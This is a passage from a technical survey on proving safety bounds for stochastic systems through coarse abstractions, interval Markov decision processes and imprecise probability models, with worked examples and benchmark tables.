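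Researchers often design the controller on the coarse model and then use it in the finer system. *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2026) uses the containment condition, for every state and action, to ensure that both the controller and its guarantee carry over. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves a similar result by matching each point of a continuous space with the cell that contains it. Its coarse model gives a lower bound on the probability that the real system meets its specification.

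Badings and Abate (2025), in *Probabilistic Alternating Simulations for Policy Synthesis in Uncertain Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, treat the case in which both models contain chance and Knightian uncertainty, and the two models may even have different actions. They describe the condition as a game between an antagonist, who tries to show that the models don't match, and a protagonist, who tries to show that they do:

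1. The antagonist chooses an action in the coarse model.
2. The protagonist chooses an action in the finer system to imitate it.
3. The antagonist chooses any disturbance that the finer system allows.
4. The protagonist chooses a disturbance in the coarse model.

The protagonist wins if the two resulting distributions match cell by cell. If the protagonist can win from every pair of matching states, engineers can turn any controller for the coarse model into one for the finer system with the same guarantee. The last two moves are again the containment condition, which requires the coarse model to have a matching distribution for whatever the finer system does.

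Badings and Abate apply this to a simplified car described by its position, direction and speed. Its steering is subject to random noise, and its drag and steering sensitivity are known only to within an interval. They point out that their adversary may pick a new drag at every step, although the real drag in their example is fixed but unknown. This makes the bounds wider than necessary. Bart and colleagues' result doesn't help, because interval Markov chains cannot represent one unknown quantity that affects many transitions at once. Requiring the drag to stay constant would make the model far harder to solve.

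### Computing bounds for large Markov chains

Erreygers and De Bock (2018), in *Computing Inferences for Large-Scale Continuous-Time Markov Chains by Combining Lumping with Imprecision*, use sets of probabilities to reduce computation. They start from a fine Markov chain that they know exactly but has too many states to solve. They merge states to make the chain small enough, and use an imprecise model to account for the information lost in merging.

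Their chains can change state at any moment, so they work with rates. For different states x and y, Q(x, y) is the probability per unit of time of jumping from x to y. Q(x, x) is negative and makes each row add up to zero. As before, Q(x, B) is the sum over the fine states in cell B. For a quantity g that has one value in each cell, they define the lower transition rate operator R by:

Rg(A) = min over x in A of Σ over B of Q(x, B)·g(B)

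This is the slowest rate at which the expected value of g can rise, or the fastest at which it can fall, over all the fine states in A. To cover a period t, they divide it into n short intervals, add (t/n)·Rg to g in each, and let n grow without limit. The result is the lower transition operator Tₜ:

Tₜg = limit of (I + (t/n)·R)ⁿ g as n grows

Here I leaves g unchanged, and the power means applying the step n times. Their Theorem 1 states that if π is the starting distribution over the cells and f has one value in each cell, then:

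π·Tₜf ≤ expected value of f at time t ≤ −π·Tₜ(−f)

The middle term is the fine chain's exact expected value. The theorem is the continuous-time counterpart of the induction above. For a machine that fails at a rate of 0.01 per hour when cool and 0.05 when warm, it bounds the probability of failure within ten hours between 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.095 and 1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.393, close to the hourly model's 0.096 and 0.401.

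A later journal article by Erreygers and De Bock, *Bounding Inferences for Large-Scale Continuous-Time Markov Chains*, extends the theorem to quantities that vary within a cell, using the largest value in the cell for the upper bound and the smallest for the lower. It also covers quantities that depend on the state at finitely many times. The article proves that the one-step bounds hold whatever the history of the coarse process, as they did for the machine's changing hourly risk. It also shows that the set of coarse rate matrices contains only one matrix exactly when the fine chain is lumpable.

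### A test on a queue

Erreygers and De Bock tested their method on a queueing network from Franceschinis and Muntz. Five customers circulate between a single server and a group of four parallel servers. Two of the parallel servers work at rate 1 and two at rate 1.01. The fine model has 126 states and records how many customers are at each server. The coarse model has 18 states and records how many parallel servers have no customers, one customer, two customers and so on, but not which servers these are.

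The network is small enough to solve exactly, so the bounds can be compared with the true values:

| Long-run average | Exact value | Erreygers and De Bock | Franceschinis and Muntz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean queue length | 1.2734 | 1.2664 to 1.2802 | 1.2507 to 1.3859 |
| Customers served per unit of time | 0.9828 | 0.9826 to 0.9831 | 0.9676 to 0.9835 |

For the queue length, the new interval is about a tenth as wide as the old one. (According to the journal article, "queue length" here means the total number of customers at the four parallel servers. The other customers, 3.73 on average, are at the single server.) These figures come from a second theorem, for long-run averages, whose method repeats a short step of the same kind until the bounds stop changing.

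The bounds are so tight partly because the parallel servers are almost identical, which makes the chain nearly lumpable. The journal article has results for a similar network by Buchholz. In that network the single server is faster, and the rates of the parallel servers differ by either 1% or 10%. The last two columns give the exact number of customers served per unit of time, followed by the bounds.

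| Parallel servers | Customers | Fine states | Coarse states | Rates 1% apart | Rates 10% apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 336 | 45 | 2.520 (2.511 to 2.530) | 2.611 (2.529 to 2.713) |
| 6 | 10 | 13,013 | 215 | 3.689 (3.678 to 3.702) | 3.802 (3.707 to 3.930) |
| 8 | 10 | 68,068 | 232 | 4.100 (4.088 to 4.113) | 4.202 (4.103 to 4.320) |

The intervals' width depends mainly on how differently the fine states in a cell behave, and much less on how many fine states there are. When the difference between the servers is ten times as large, the intervals are roughly nine times as wide. From the first row to the last, the number of fine states grows about 200-fold, but the intervals widen by less than a third with a 1% difference between the servers and by less than a fifth with a 10% difference.

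Buchholz's method, which improves on Franceschinis and Muntz's, does almost as well. For the network in the first row with rates 1% apart, it gives bounds of 2.509 and 2.532. Erreygers and De Bock add that his bounds may cover a more general case, where the servers' exact rates are unknown.

The choice of cells also matters. Erreygers and De Bock warn against merging all the states that have the same value of the quantity of interest, as the machine example does by keeping only "running" and "failed", because this can leave too few cells and make the bounds very wide. They recommend using a natural higher-level description instead, such as the number of servers with each queue length. With such cells, finding the minimum over a cell can require comparing as few as two to four cases, and a computer usually doesn't need to build the full table of fine rates.

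This makes the method practical for chains that can't be solved exactly. In earlier work on a telecommunications network, Erreygers and De Bock reduced a chain with 1,221,759 states to one with 35,301. They could still compute the bounds, even though exact methods could not handle the larger chain.

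## Which claims do not carry over?

The induction in the previous section covers events that engineers can describe using cells alone, such as "the machine has failed". Readers can easily assume that the proved limit applies more broadly. The same machine, whose control panel shows "running" whether it is cool or warm, illustrates this mistake.

### Events inside a cell

Suppose the coarse model gives "running" a probability of 0.9. The probability that the machine is warm could then be anything from 0 to 0.9, because a running machine might be warm always, sometimes, or never. Further work on the coarse model cannot narrow this range, because the panel looks the same in every case.

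The general rule uses inner and outer measure. Call an event coarse if it is a union of whole cells. For any event A in the fine model:

inner measure of A = largest P(B) over coarse events B contained in A

outer measure of A = smallest P(B) over coarse events B that contain A

The only coarse event contained in "warm" is the impossible event, so the inner measure of "warm" is 0. The smallest coarse event that contains "warm" is "running", so the outer measure of "warm" is 0.9. *Visions of a generalized probability theory* (2018) relates inner measures to belief functions, whose values can serve as lower limits on unknown probabilities. Here the credal set contains every fine distribution that gives "running" a probability of 0.9.

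If the coarse probabilities are intervals, the inner measure uses the lower limits and the outer measure uses the upper ones. After one hour, the machine is running with probability between 0.95 and 0.99, so in the coarse model the probability of "warm" can be anywhere from 0 to 0.99. In the fine model it is 0.20 after a cool start and 0.65 after a warm one.

This matters most when the harm is a fine event. Suppose a warm machine burns anyone who touches it. A sound abstraction must then label the whole "running" cell harmful, so the upper probability of harm is 1 from the start. To get a useful bound, engineers have to split the cell.

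A cell can include harmless states and still give an upper bound on the probability of harm, though, as long as it contains all the harmful ones. Suppose a tank's seal melts above 97 degrees, and one cell covers all temperatures above 90. If the tank enters that cell within a year with probability at most one in 10,000, then the seal melts within that year with at most the same probability, and this follows without analysing what happens between 90 and 97 degrees.

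A harm that can occur in every cell has an outer measure of 1. For example, a plant's model might record temperature and pressure but not toxic fumes. The model then puts no limit on the probability of fumes, however small the proved probability of a rupture.

### A constant or a new choice every hour?

In the coarse model, a running machine fails within the hour with probability between 0.01 and 0.05. Assuming that this probability is constant but unmeasured can give a limit that is too low.

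Suppose a cool machine always warms up in its first hour unless it fails. It fails in exactly the second hour with probability 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495. With a constant hourly probability r, this probability would be (1 − r)·r, which is at most 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for any r in the interval, so the constant reading gives an upper limit that is too low. It can also give a lower limit that is too high. A warm machine that always cools down fails in exactly the second hour with probability 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095, but no constant in the interval gives less than 0.0099.

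The limits are correct if the adversary can choose a new probability every hour. It needs this freedom because a coarse-grained process usually has memory, as the panel readings did. Erreygers and De Bock's set therefore includes processes whose rates change with time and depend on the past.

*Model-Checking Markov Chains in the Presence of Uncertainties* (Sen, Viswanathan and Agha, 2006) calls a model with the constant reading an "uncertain Markov chain" and one with a new choice before every step an "interval Markov decision process". *Satisfiability Bounds for ω-regular Properties in Interval-valued Markov Chains* (2018) keeps both definitions and lets the adversary's choice depend on the whole path so far. *Approximate Abstractions of Markov Chains with Interval Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (2018), which is about simplifying Markov chains, uses the reading with a new choice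 at each visit.

Bart and colleagues proved that the two readings agree on the largest and smallest probability of ever reaching a state. The readings can disagree when there is a deadline, because the worst choice may depend on how much time is left, as it did for the cracked and worn machines.

Sen and colleagues show that the readings can also disagree about specifications that contain two or more statements about probability. For example, every Markov chain satisfies the claim "the probability of failure in the next hour is at most 0.03, or it is more than 0.03", so the claim is true under the constant reading. But when the adversary chooses at each step, Sen and colleagues count a statement about probability as true only if it holds for every choice. Neither half of the claim holds for every choice, so the whole claim is false.

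Negated claims are riskier to carry over. Under the same rule, "it is not true that the probability of failure is at most 0.03" holds in the coarse model, because the adversary can choose 0.05, but it is false for a cool machine, which fails with probability 0.01. Failing to prove a limit in the coarse model therefore does not prove that the system exceeds it.

The constant reading suits an unknown that is fixed, such as the car's drag in the previous section. It is harder to compute with because the same unknown appears at many steps and the equations multiply unknowns together. Sen and colleagues proved that checking a specification under this reading is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. They found no comparable obstacle for the other reading.

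### What the controller can see

Suppose the machine can run fast or slow. Slow running protects a warm machine but lets the oil thicken in a cool one. The probabilities of failure in the next hour, again invented, are:

| | Cool | Warm | Range in the coarse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Slow | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 to 0.04 |

An engineer sees that an AI controller runs a machine fast half the time. She models its choice as a coin toss, which gives an upper limit of (0.05 + 0.04)/2 = 0.045 on the probability of failure in the next hour. But the controller has a thermometer and runs the machine fast exactly when the machine is warm. A warm machine then fails with probability 0.05, which is above her limit. Both of her ranges are correct, and so is her count of how often the controller chooses each speed, but she wrongly assumed that the choice is independent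 of the temperature.

Either of the two conditions from the previous section restores the guarantee. One is that the controller uses only the panel. It can remember all earlier readings, because Gracia and Lahijanian let a strategy depend on the whole coarse path so far. Whatever action it takes, the distribution at the true fine state still belongs to the set for that action. The controller could also toss a real coin, and then the limit of 0.045 would be correct.

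Alternatively, the coarse model can allow for every action the controller might take in the cell. The range for the next hour is then 0.01 to 0.05, which covers even a controller designed to break the machine. This is the safer choice if engineers cannot be sure what information reaches the controller. For instance, an AI system with a microphone might detect from the sound that the machine is warm.

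Extra information can also help a controller. In the coarse model, the lowest provable limit on the probability of failure in the next hour is 0.04, which comes from running the machine slow. A controller with a thermometer can keep that probability at or below 0.02 by running the machine fast when it is cool and slow when it is warm. So the claim that no controller can do better than 0.04 does not carry over from the coarse model.

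The difference comes from the order of moves. In *Compositional Reasoning for Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2016), as is usual for these models, the controller picks an action first, and then nature, an imagined adversary, picks a distribution from the set for that action. Nature can therefore make the machine warm in response to the controller's choice to run it fast. In the real machine, the temperature is already set when the controller acts, and a controller with a thermometer can respond to it.

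### Conditional probabilities and several times at once

Adding a coarse model's limits on events at single times does not always give the model's own limit on a claim about several times. The upper probability of failure is 0.05 for the first hour and 0.0495 for exactly the second hour. These add up to 0.0995 for failure within two hours, but the coarse model's own limit is 0.0975. The sum is valid but loose, because the two worst cases require different probabilities in the first hour.

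Engineers can get the tighter limit by repeating the induction with a separate value for each history of coarse states. The proof still works because containment holds at every fine state, whatever happened earlier. It covers any quantity that depends on the coarse states at finitely many steps. Gracia and Lahijanian also treat claims with no fixed deadline, such as reaching a target region without first entering a harmful one. They note that more complex requirements about the order of events reduce to this form once the state includes the necessary memory.

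Conditional probabilities need more care because they are ratios. Suppose a machine is known to have failed within two hours, and the question is how likely it is that it failed in the first. Dividing the upper probability of failure in the first hour by the upper probability of failure within two hours gives 0.05/0.0975, or about 0.51. But for a warm machine that always cools down, the correct answer is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.0095), or about 0.84. Dividing 0.05 by the lower probability of failure within two hours, 0.0199, gives a valid upper bound of about 2.5, but this is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

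A sound method turns the ratio into an ordinary expectation. To prove that the probability of A given B is at most c, consider a bet that pays 1 − c if both happen, loses c if B happens without A, and is otherwise void. If the upper expectation of the bet is at most 0, then:

P(A and B) ≤ c·P(B)

for every distribution in the set. Dividing by P(B) gives the claim whenever B has a positive probability. If A and B are coarse events, the bet depends only on coarse states, so its upper expectation carries over. For the investigator's question, the smallest c that passes is about 0.84.

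The condition must also be a coarse event, unless it concerns only the present and the past. Knowing the current temperature doesn't invalidate the one-step limits, because they hold for both cool and warm machines. But if we learn that a machine that started warm had failed or was warm an hour later, the probability that it failed is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.65), or about 0.07, which is above the coarse limit of 0.05. The coarse model even allows this probability to be 1, because it allows a machine that always ends the hour cool or failed.

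For systems that can change state at any moment, Erreygers and De Bock in 2018 left conditional expectations to future work. Their later theorem covers claims that depend on the state at finitely many times, but not claims that depend on the state at every moment in a period, such as "the queue is longer than ten for less than an hour in total today".

Comparisons between two runs, such as the one in Dalrymple's sample specification, have a similar problem. If the controller has no effect on the machine, the risk is the same in both runs, but two separate intervals from 0.01 to 0.05 allow a difference of up to 0.04. Engineers can avoid this by treating both runs as one system, so the adversary must use the same hidden temperature for both.

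### Changing the list of outcomes

So far we have taken the coarse model's sets as given. In practice, engineers often estimate them from data, and the estimate can depend on how they list the outcomes.

Suppose a machine has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and treat the hours as independent. A Bayesian with no other information might use a uniform prior, which makes all possible sets of long-run proportions equally likely. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, gives the resulting probability that the next observation belongs to some event:

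(a + J)/(n + K)

Here n is the number of observations, a is how many of them belonged to the event, K is the number of outcomes on the list, and J is how many of those outcomes make up the event. In effect, the prior adds one imaginary observation of each outcome, so a longer list adds more imaginary observations.

| List of outcomes | Probability of failure, uniform prior | Walley's interval |
|---|---|---|
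| Running, failed | 1/1,002 ≈ 0.0010 | 0 to 0.0020 |
| Running, ten kinds of failure | 10/1,011 ≈ 0.0099 | 0 to 0.0020 |
| A thousand levels of output, failed | 1/2,001 ≈ 0.0005 | 0 to 0.0020 |

If the specification allows a failure probability of 0.005, the machine passes with the first list and fails with the second, although the evidence is the same.

Walley (1996), in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, proposed the representation invariance principle, which requires that inferences from data not depend on the list of outcomes used to describe them. In his example, someone draws marbles from a bag without knowing which colours it contains, so they cannot list all the possible outcomes beforehand. In the formal version by de Cooman, Miranda and Quaeghebeur (2007), in *Representation insensitivity in immediate prediction under exchangeability*, merging outcomes before making a prediction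 must give the same answer as merging them afterwards.

Walley's own method, the imprecise Dirichlet model, satisfies the principle. It fixes the total number of imaginary observations at s, whatever the length of the list, and allows every way of sharing them among the outcomes. The lower probability of an event gives it none of them and the upper probability gives it all of them:

a/(n + s) ≤ P(event) ≤ (a + s)/(n + s)

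The table uses s = 2. Bernard explains that s is the number of observations needed to halve the initial uncertainty, and Walley suggested a value of 1 or 2. Among the usual single priors Bernard compares, only Haldane's satisfies the principle. It adds no imaginary observations, so after 1,000 hours without a failure it gives failure a probability of zero.

The principle removes the effect of the list, but Walley's interval can still exclude the true probability. A machine that fails with probability 0.003 each hour has about a 5% chance of surviving 1,000 hours, and if it does, its true failure probability lies outside the interval.

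Some researchers think that invariance is too strong a requirement. Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, consider an object we know nothing about. The principle of maximum entropy, which picks the most spread-out distribution that fits the evidence, gives a probability of 1/2 that the object is colourful. If "colourful" means "red, blue or green", and each colour may be present or absent, the probability becomes 7/8, because seven of the eight combinations include at least one colour.

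Halpern and Koller prove that when the evidence consists only of certainties, a method that gives the same answer under every legitimate change of description can conclude little more than what follows by logic. It cannot even assume by default that two unrelated facts are independent. They therefore recommend requiring invariance only under a limited class of changes. Losing default assumptions like independence seriously limits everyday reasoning, but a worst-case proof already does without them, since it uses only what holds for every distribution the model allows.

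The demand for invariance can also prevent learning. *Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry* (2008) shows that the vacuous model is the only model of ignorance that stays the same under every transformation of the outcomes. According to *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009), updating that model on data gives only vacuous results. Walley's model can learn because it is vacuous about the next observation but not about everything. Other methods also satisfy his principle, including the one in *A New Method for Multinomial Inference using Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2024).

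Coolen and Augustin (2005), in *Learning from multinomial data*, reject the principle itself. They argue that a more detailed list of outcomes leaves less information about each one, so the interval can reasonably widen. They also find some of Walley's answers too strong. For example, after one red marble is drawn, his lower probability that the next is red is already 1/2 with s = 1, or 1/3 with s = 2.

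In Coolen and Augustin's alternative, each colour occupies a single segment of a wheel, and n observations divide the wheel into n equal slices. The next observation is equally likely to fall in any slice, and the probability bounds come from the most extreme arrangements of colours that fit the data. Suppose the first three marbles are yellow, blue and white. The probability that the next is red or yellow lies between 0 and 1 if the record names all three colours, but between 0 and 2/3 if it gives only "one red or yellow, two others". Coolen and Augustin replace Walley's principle with two weaker requirements, that intervals from different lists of categories must overlap and that a finer list must never give a narrower interval.

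Their strongest example concerns outcomes nobody has seen yet. Two hypothetical plants have each had six accidents, all from the same cause at the first plant and each from a different cause at the second. With s = 2, Walley's upper probability that the next accident has a new cause is 1/4 at both plants, because his formula does not depend on how many causes have appeared. Coolen and Augustin's upper probability is 1/6 at the first plant and 1 at the second.

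## How are the bounds computed for a continuous physical system?

A temperature can take infinitely many values, so engineers cannot check the containment condition one fine state at a time, as they can for a queue. The usual method covers all the states in a cell at once and produces an interval Markov decision process (interval MDP), a finite model with states, actions, and a lower and upper limit on each transition probability. A worst-case calculation on this model then gives a bound for the physical system.

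### From a temperature to a table of intervals

The method starts from a rule for the next state:

next state = f(x, u, w)

Here x is the present state, u is the controller's action and w is a random disturbance drawn independently from the same distribution at each step. In an invented example, a tank's temperature an hour from now is 0.5x + u + w. The heater setting u is 40, w is uniformly distributed between −10 and 10 degrees, and harm occurs at 90 degrees.

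First, engineers divide the temperatures into cells: the 60s (from 60 up to 70), the 70s, the 80s, and "90 or more". With this heater setting, a tank that starts at 60 degrees or above never falls below 60. Next, they divide the disturbance into regions, for example five regions with probability 0.2 each. For each cell and region, they then work out the reachable set, which contains every next temperature that any start in the cell and any disturbance in the region can produce. For a tank in the 80s, 0.5x + 40 lies between 80 and 85, so the reachable sets are:

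| Disturbance | Next temperature |
|---|---|
| −10 to −6 | 70 to 79 |
| −6 to −2 | 74 to 83 |
| −2 to 2 | 78 to 87 |
| 2 to 6 | 82 to 91 |
| 6 to 10 | 86 to 95 |

Finally, they add up probabilities. For a transition from cell A to cell B under action u, Gracia and Lahijanian use these limits:

lower limit = sum of P(c) over the regions c whose reachable set lies wholly inside B

upper limit = sum of P(c) over the regions c whose reachable set touches B

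From the 80s, only the first reachable set lies inside the 70s, but the first three touch the 70s, so the probability of that transition is between 0.2 and 0.6. The last two sets touch "90 or more" and neither lies inside it, so the probability of harm in the next hour is between 0 and 0.4. The full table is:

| From | To the 60s | To the 70s | To the 80s | To 90 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60s | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 |
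| 70s | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0 |
| 80s | 0 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.4 |

The intervals are correct for every temperature in a cell. If the disturbance falls in a region whose reachable set lies inside B, the tank ends up in B wherever in the cell it started. If the reachable set does not overlap B, the tank cannot end up there. The containment condition therefore holds, so bounds proved for the table also hold for the tank.

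The exact probability of harm in the next hour rises from 0 at 80 degrees to almost 0.25 just below 90, so the upper limit of 0.4 is too high. Using twenty disturbance regions instead of five lowers the limit to 0.25. But finer regions cannot make every interval exact. A tank in the 70s stays there with probability exactly 0.5, whatever its temperature, yet the interval for this transition stops narrowing at 0.25 to 0.75. This is because the cell is ten degrees wide, which makes every reachable set at least five degrees wide, and only narrower cells can reduce that minimum.

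Disturbances with no maximum size, such as Gaussian noise, need one more region for everything beyond a cut-off. If that region's reachable set includes harmful states, its whole probability counts towards harm at every step. A cut-off at three standard deviations would add 0.27% per step, which is 27 times a limit of one in 10,000. In one benchmark, Gracia and Lahijanian place the cut-off at seven standard deviations, which leaves a probability of about five in a trillion beyond it.

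The tank's rule is simple enough to give exact reachable sets. For most nonlinear systems, software computes a larger set that is certain to contain the true one. The bounds remain valid because a larger set touches more cells and lies inside fewer, so the intervals can only widen, though they can widen a lot. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) attributes the zeros among its interval limits to this enlargement.

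### Robust value iteration

Robust value iteration is the step-by-step worst-case calculation used earlier for the machine, with intervals as the credal sets and a choice of actions. Let Vₙ(A) be the upper limit on the probability of harm within n steps, starting from cell A. V₀ is 1 for the harmful cell and 0 for the others, and the harmful cell keeps its value of 1 throughout. For every other cell:

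Vₙ₊₁(A) = min over actions u of max over p in M(A, u) of Σ over B of p(B)·Vₙ(B)

The maximum is the adversary's choice. Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2024), in *IntervalMDP.jl*, describe a quick way to find it, which goes back to work by Givan, Leach and Dean in 2000:

1. Rank the next cells from most to least dangerous, using the values from the previous round.
2. Give each cell its lower limit.
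3. Hand out the remaining probability in order of danger, filling each cell up to its upper limit before moving to the next.

After the first round, the 80s have a value of 0.4, and the 60s and 70s have 0. When the second round updates the 80s, the 70s must receive their lower limit of 0.2, which leaves a probability of 0.8 to assign. The harmful cell gets 0.4, its maximum, and the 80s get the other 0.4. The new value for the 80s is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.56.

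| Hours | Starting in the 60s | Starting in the 70s | Starting in the 80s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.160 | 0.240 | 0.560 |
| 3 | 0.352 | 0.432 | 0.672 |

Each limit holds for every starting temperature in its cell. Over two hours, the exact risk for a tank in the 70s runs from 0.016 at 70 degrees to almost 0.063 just below 80, well under the limit of 0.24. With twenty disturbance regions, the limit falls to 0.125. This is still about twice the highest exact risk because the width of the cells lets the adversary act each hour as if the tank were at the hottest point of its cell.

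If the heater has several settings, the calculation finds the worst-case risk of each setting in each cell and keeps the setting with the lowest. The real controller then applies the setting chosen for the cell that contains the current temperature. When there is a deadline, the best setting can also depend on the time left. Gracia and Lahijanian work instead with the probability of reaching a goal without entering a harmful region. They calculate this probability for the chosen controller under both the worst and the best distributions in the sets, and prove that, from every starting point, the true probability lies between the two results.

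For claims without a deadline, the values for harm rise towards the answer from below, so stopping early gives a number that is too low to be an upper limit. The tank will overheat eventually with probability 1, but after three rounds the largest value is only 0.672. Mathiesen and colleagues let the user stop when the values change by less than a chosen amount, but this doesn't prove that the remaining changes are small. *IMPaCT* (Wooding and Lavaei, 2024) instead uses interval iteration, in which a second sequence of values approaches the answer from above.

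### Uncertain parameters and unknown noise

So far, we have assumed that engineers know both the rule and the distribution of the disturbance. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2023) relaxes both assumptions for systems with linear dynamics. In its main example, a drone flies in the wind, and its mass is between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. Weather data can provide probabilities for the wind, but no one knows how likely each mass is, so the paper treats the wind as random and the mass as Knightian uncertainty.

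Each action steers the drone towards a target region under a simplified model that assumes a mass of 1 kg and no wind. To find where the drone might end up, Badings and colleagues enlarge the target region to cover every error that a different mass could cause, then shift the result by one sample of the noise. Repeating this for N samples gives N sets of possible next states.

They then count how many of these sets lie inside each cell and how many touch it. Because a sample can be unrepresentative, the counts need a safety margin. For the upper limit, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on how far a sample average can stray, gives:

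upper limit = (number of sets that touch the cell)/N + √(ln(1/β)/(2N))

Here β is the accepted chance that the upper limit is too low. The lower limit comes from a different statistical method. If the model has at most K different intervals, the probability that all of them are correct is at least 1 − 2βK.

The margin matters for rare harms. With 20,000 samples and a β of one in a million, the margin is about 0.019, so even an event that never occurs in the sample gets an upper limit on its probability of nearly 2% per step.

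In the drone experiment, the controller must reach a position of at least 8 within 12 steps while keeping its speed below 10. Badings and colleagues used 480 cells and 20,000 samples, and the calculation took about three seconds. They compared their controller with one designed as if the mass were exactly 1 kg. They called a controller unsafe from a starting state if its simulated success rate fell below the lower bound proved for that state. At the edge of the mass range, the controller designed for 1 kg was unsafe from 6% of the starting states. Their own controller was safe from all of them, and remained so for masses well outside the range. They set the noise almost to zero to isolate the effect of the mass, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the method works when the noise and the uncertainty about the mass are both large.

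The second experiment concerns a building with five rooms, each with a radiator whose output is uncertain by ±10%. The controller must keep every room within 2.5 degrees of 21 °C for five hours. The state consists of ten temperatures, far too many for a single grid. Even a two-room version with the coarsest grid ran out of memory.

Badings and colleagues therefore analysed each room separately and treated the heat from its neighbours as a further Knightian disturbance. They could bound this disturbance because two rooms within the permitted range differ by at most 5 degrees. The amount of computation then grows only in proportion to the number of rooms. On the finest grid, with 7,000 cells per room, allowing for the uncertain radiators raised the number of transitions from 52 to 82 million and the computation time from five minutes to eight.

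### Learning the rule from data

If engineers don't know the rule f, they can use the method in *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025), which needs only noisy records of a state, the action taken and the next state. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* extends it to larger systems.

The method still requires a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the next state can change when the present state changes. For the tank, this constant is 0.5. Suppose a record shows that the tank went from 84 to 88 degrees in an hour. No temperature in the 80s is more than 6 degrees from 84, so with the same disturbance, a tank anywhere in the 80s would have ended up within 3 degrees of 88, or between 85 and 91. This set overlaps both the 80s and the harmful cell but lies inside neither. The method builds such a set for every record,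 counts as before, and turns the counts into limits with Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard way to bound an unknown proportion.

The largest test is a simulated robot moving on a plane. Its state is its position and velocity in two directions, with 30 cells for each, which makes 810,000 cells in all. The robot has nine possible actions and must reach a goal region. The proved lower limit on its probability of success depends heavily on the amount of data:

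| Samples per cell and action | Proved probability of success | Time to build the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | at least 50% | 5.5 minutes |
| 5,000 | at least 79% | 25 minutes |
| 25,000 | at least 87% | 2.3 hours |

These limits hold with 95% confidence, meaning that at least 95% of the data sets the method might have received would give a correct model, while the rest may not. If engineers prove a harm limit of one in 10,000 this way, the chance of a faulty model can be as high as one in 20, which is 500 times the limit. Raising the confidence takes relatively few extra samples, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/β, where β is the allowed chance of a faulty model.

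Small probabilities take far more samples to bound tightly. The robot's model contains about two billion upper and lower limits, and the method divides the 5% chance of error among them. As a result, even if none of the 25,000 samples comes near the edge of the permitted range in some direction, the upper probability of leaving the range in that direction is still about 0.001 per step. Even with 1,000 samples per cell and action, the method needs more than seven billion records, which a simulator can supply but a real robot could not. The method also assumes that the disturbances to the four coordinates are independent and that the Lipschitz constants are correct. If either assumption is wrong, the stated confidence no longer applies.

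### Probability boxes

An interval MDP allows for a new disturbance at every step. If the only uncertainty is about the starting state and some fixed parameters, engineers can instead follow the system's equations forward from all the possible starts. Gray, Forets and colleagues (2024) do this with probability boxes in *Verified propagation of imprecise probabilities in non-linear ODEs*. A probability box gives a lower and an upper limit on the probability that a quantity is at most x, for every x. For example, it might put the probability that the tank starts at or below 80 degrees between 0.3 and 0.5. The corresponding credal set contains every distribution that satisfies the limits for every x.

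The method first computes a flowpipe, a set that contains every path the system could take from any of the starting states. This step uses no probabilities. The method then splits the set of starting states into ranges, which may overlap, and gives each one an exact probability. The flowpipe is a formula in the starting state plus an error margin, so the software can find the part that belongs to each range without solving the equations again. The last step is the same kind of sum as for an interval MDP. Suppose the final state lies in 0 to 2 with probability 0.25, in 0.5 to 1.3 with probability 0.5, and in 1 to 3 with probability 0.25, and that failure means ending between 0 and 2.5. The first two ranges lie inside the failure region and the third partly overlaps it, so the probability of failure is between 0.75 and 1.

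The flowpipe covers every moment in a period, while the interval MDP for the tank describes its temperature only on the hour. The flowpipe approach also handles fixed unknowns better. Gray and colleagues add an uncertain parameter to the state as a quantity that stays constant along each path. In an interval MDP, the adversary can choose a new value at every step.

Gray and colleagues tested the method on several systems:

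- For a simple oscillator with two uncertain starting values, they found a failure probability of at most 0.0000175 in 26 seconds. This is low enough for a limit of one in 10,000.
- For a Duffing oscillator, a standard nonlinear example, with three uncertain quantities, the upper limit was 0.076 with 20 ranges per quantity and 0.034 with 50. The second calculation took about 50 times as long.
- For a drone with twelve state variables, the probability of rising above 1.4 metres in the first five seconds was between 0.03 and 0.25. Only the starting altitude had a distribution. The other eleven variables had plain intervals, which kept the number of ranges down to 100.

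The starting values of both oscillators are correlated, and Gray and colleagues describe the correlation with a Gaussian copula, a standard formula for dependence. They know of no rigorous algorithm for evaluating it, and the one they used is accurate but gives slightly different answers each time. The figure of 0.0000175 is therefore not strictly a proved bound. Their method also does not cover disturbances that keep arriving while the system runs.

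### The size of present models

A grid with k cells along each of n coordinates has kⁿ cells. An ordinary interval MDP on this grid can need 2k²ⁿ limits for each action, since any cell might lead to any other. If the disturbances to different coordinates are independent, the probability of reaching a cell is a product with one factor per coordinate. The model can then store intervals for each coordinate separately, which takes only 2nkⁿ⁺¹ limits per action.

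*Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (2024) uses this structure for systems whose rule is known, including a six-dimensional and a seven-dimensional linear system. The table compares the memory needed with and without the structure. The unicycle and the planar robot are from *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*. For the linear systems, the figures for an ordinary interval MDP are estimates, because those models would not fit in memory.

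| System | Dimensions | Cells | Ordinary interval MDP | Separate intervals per coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 3 | 125,000 | 6.2 GB | 0.4 GB |
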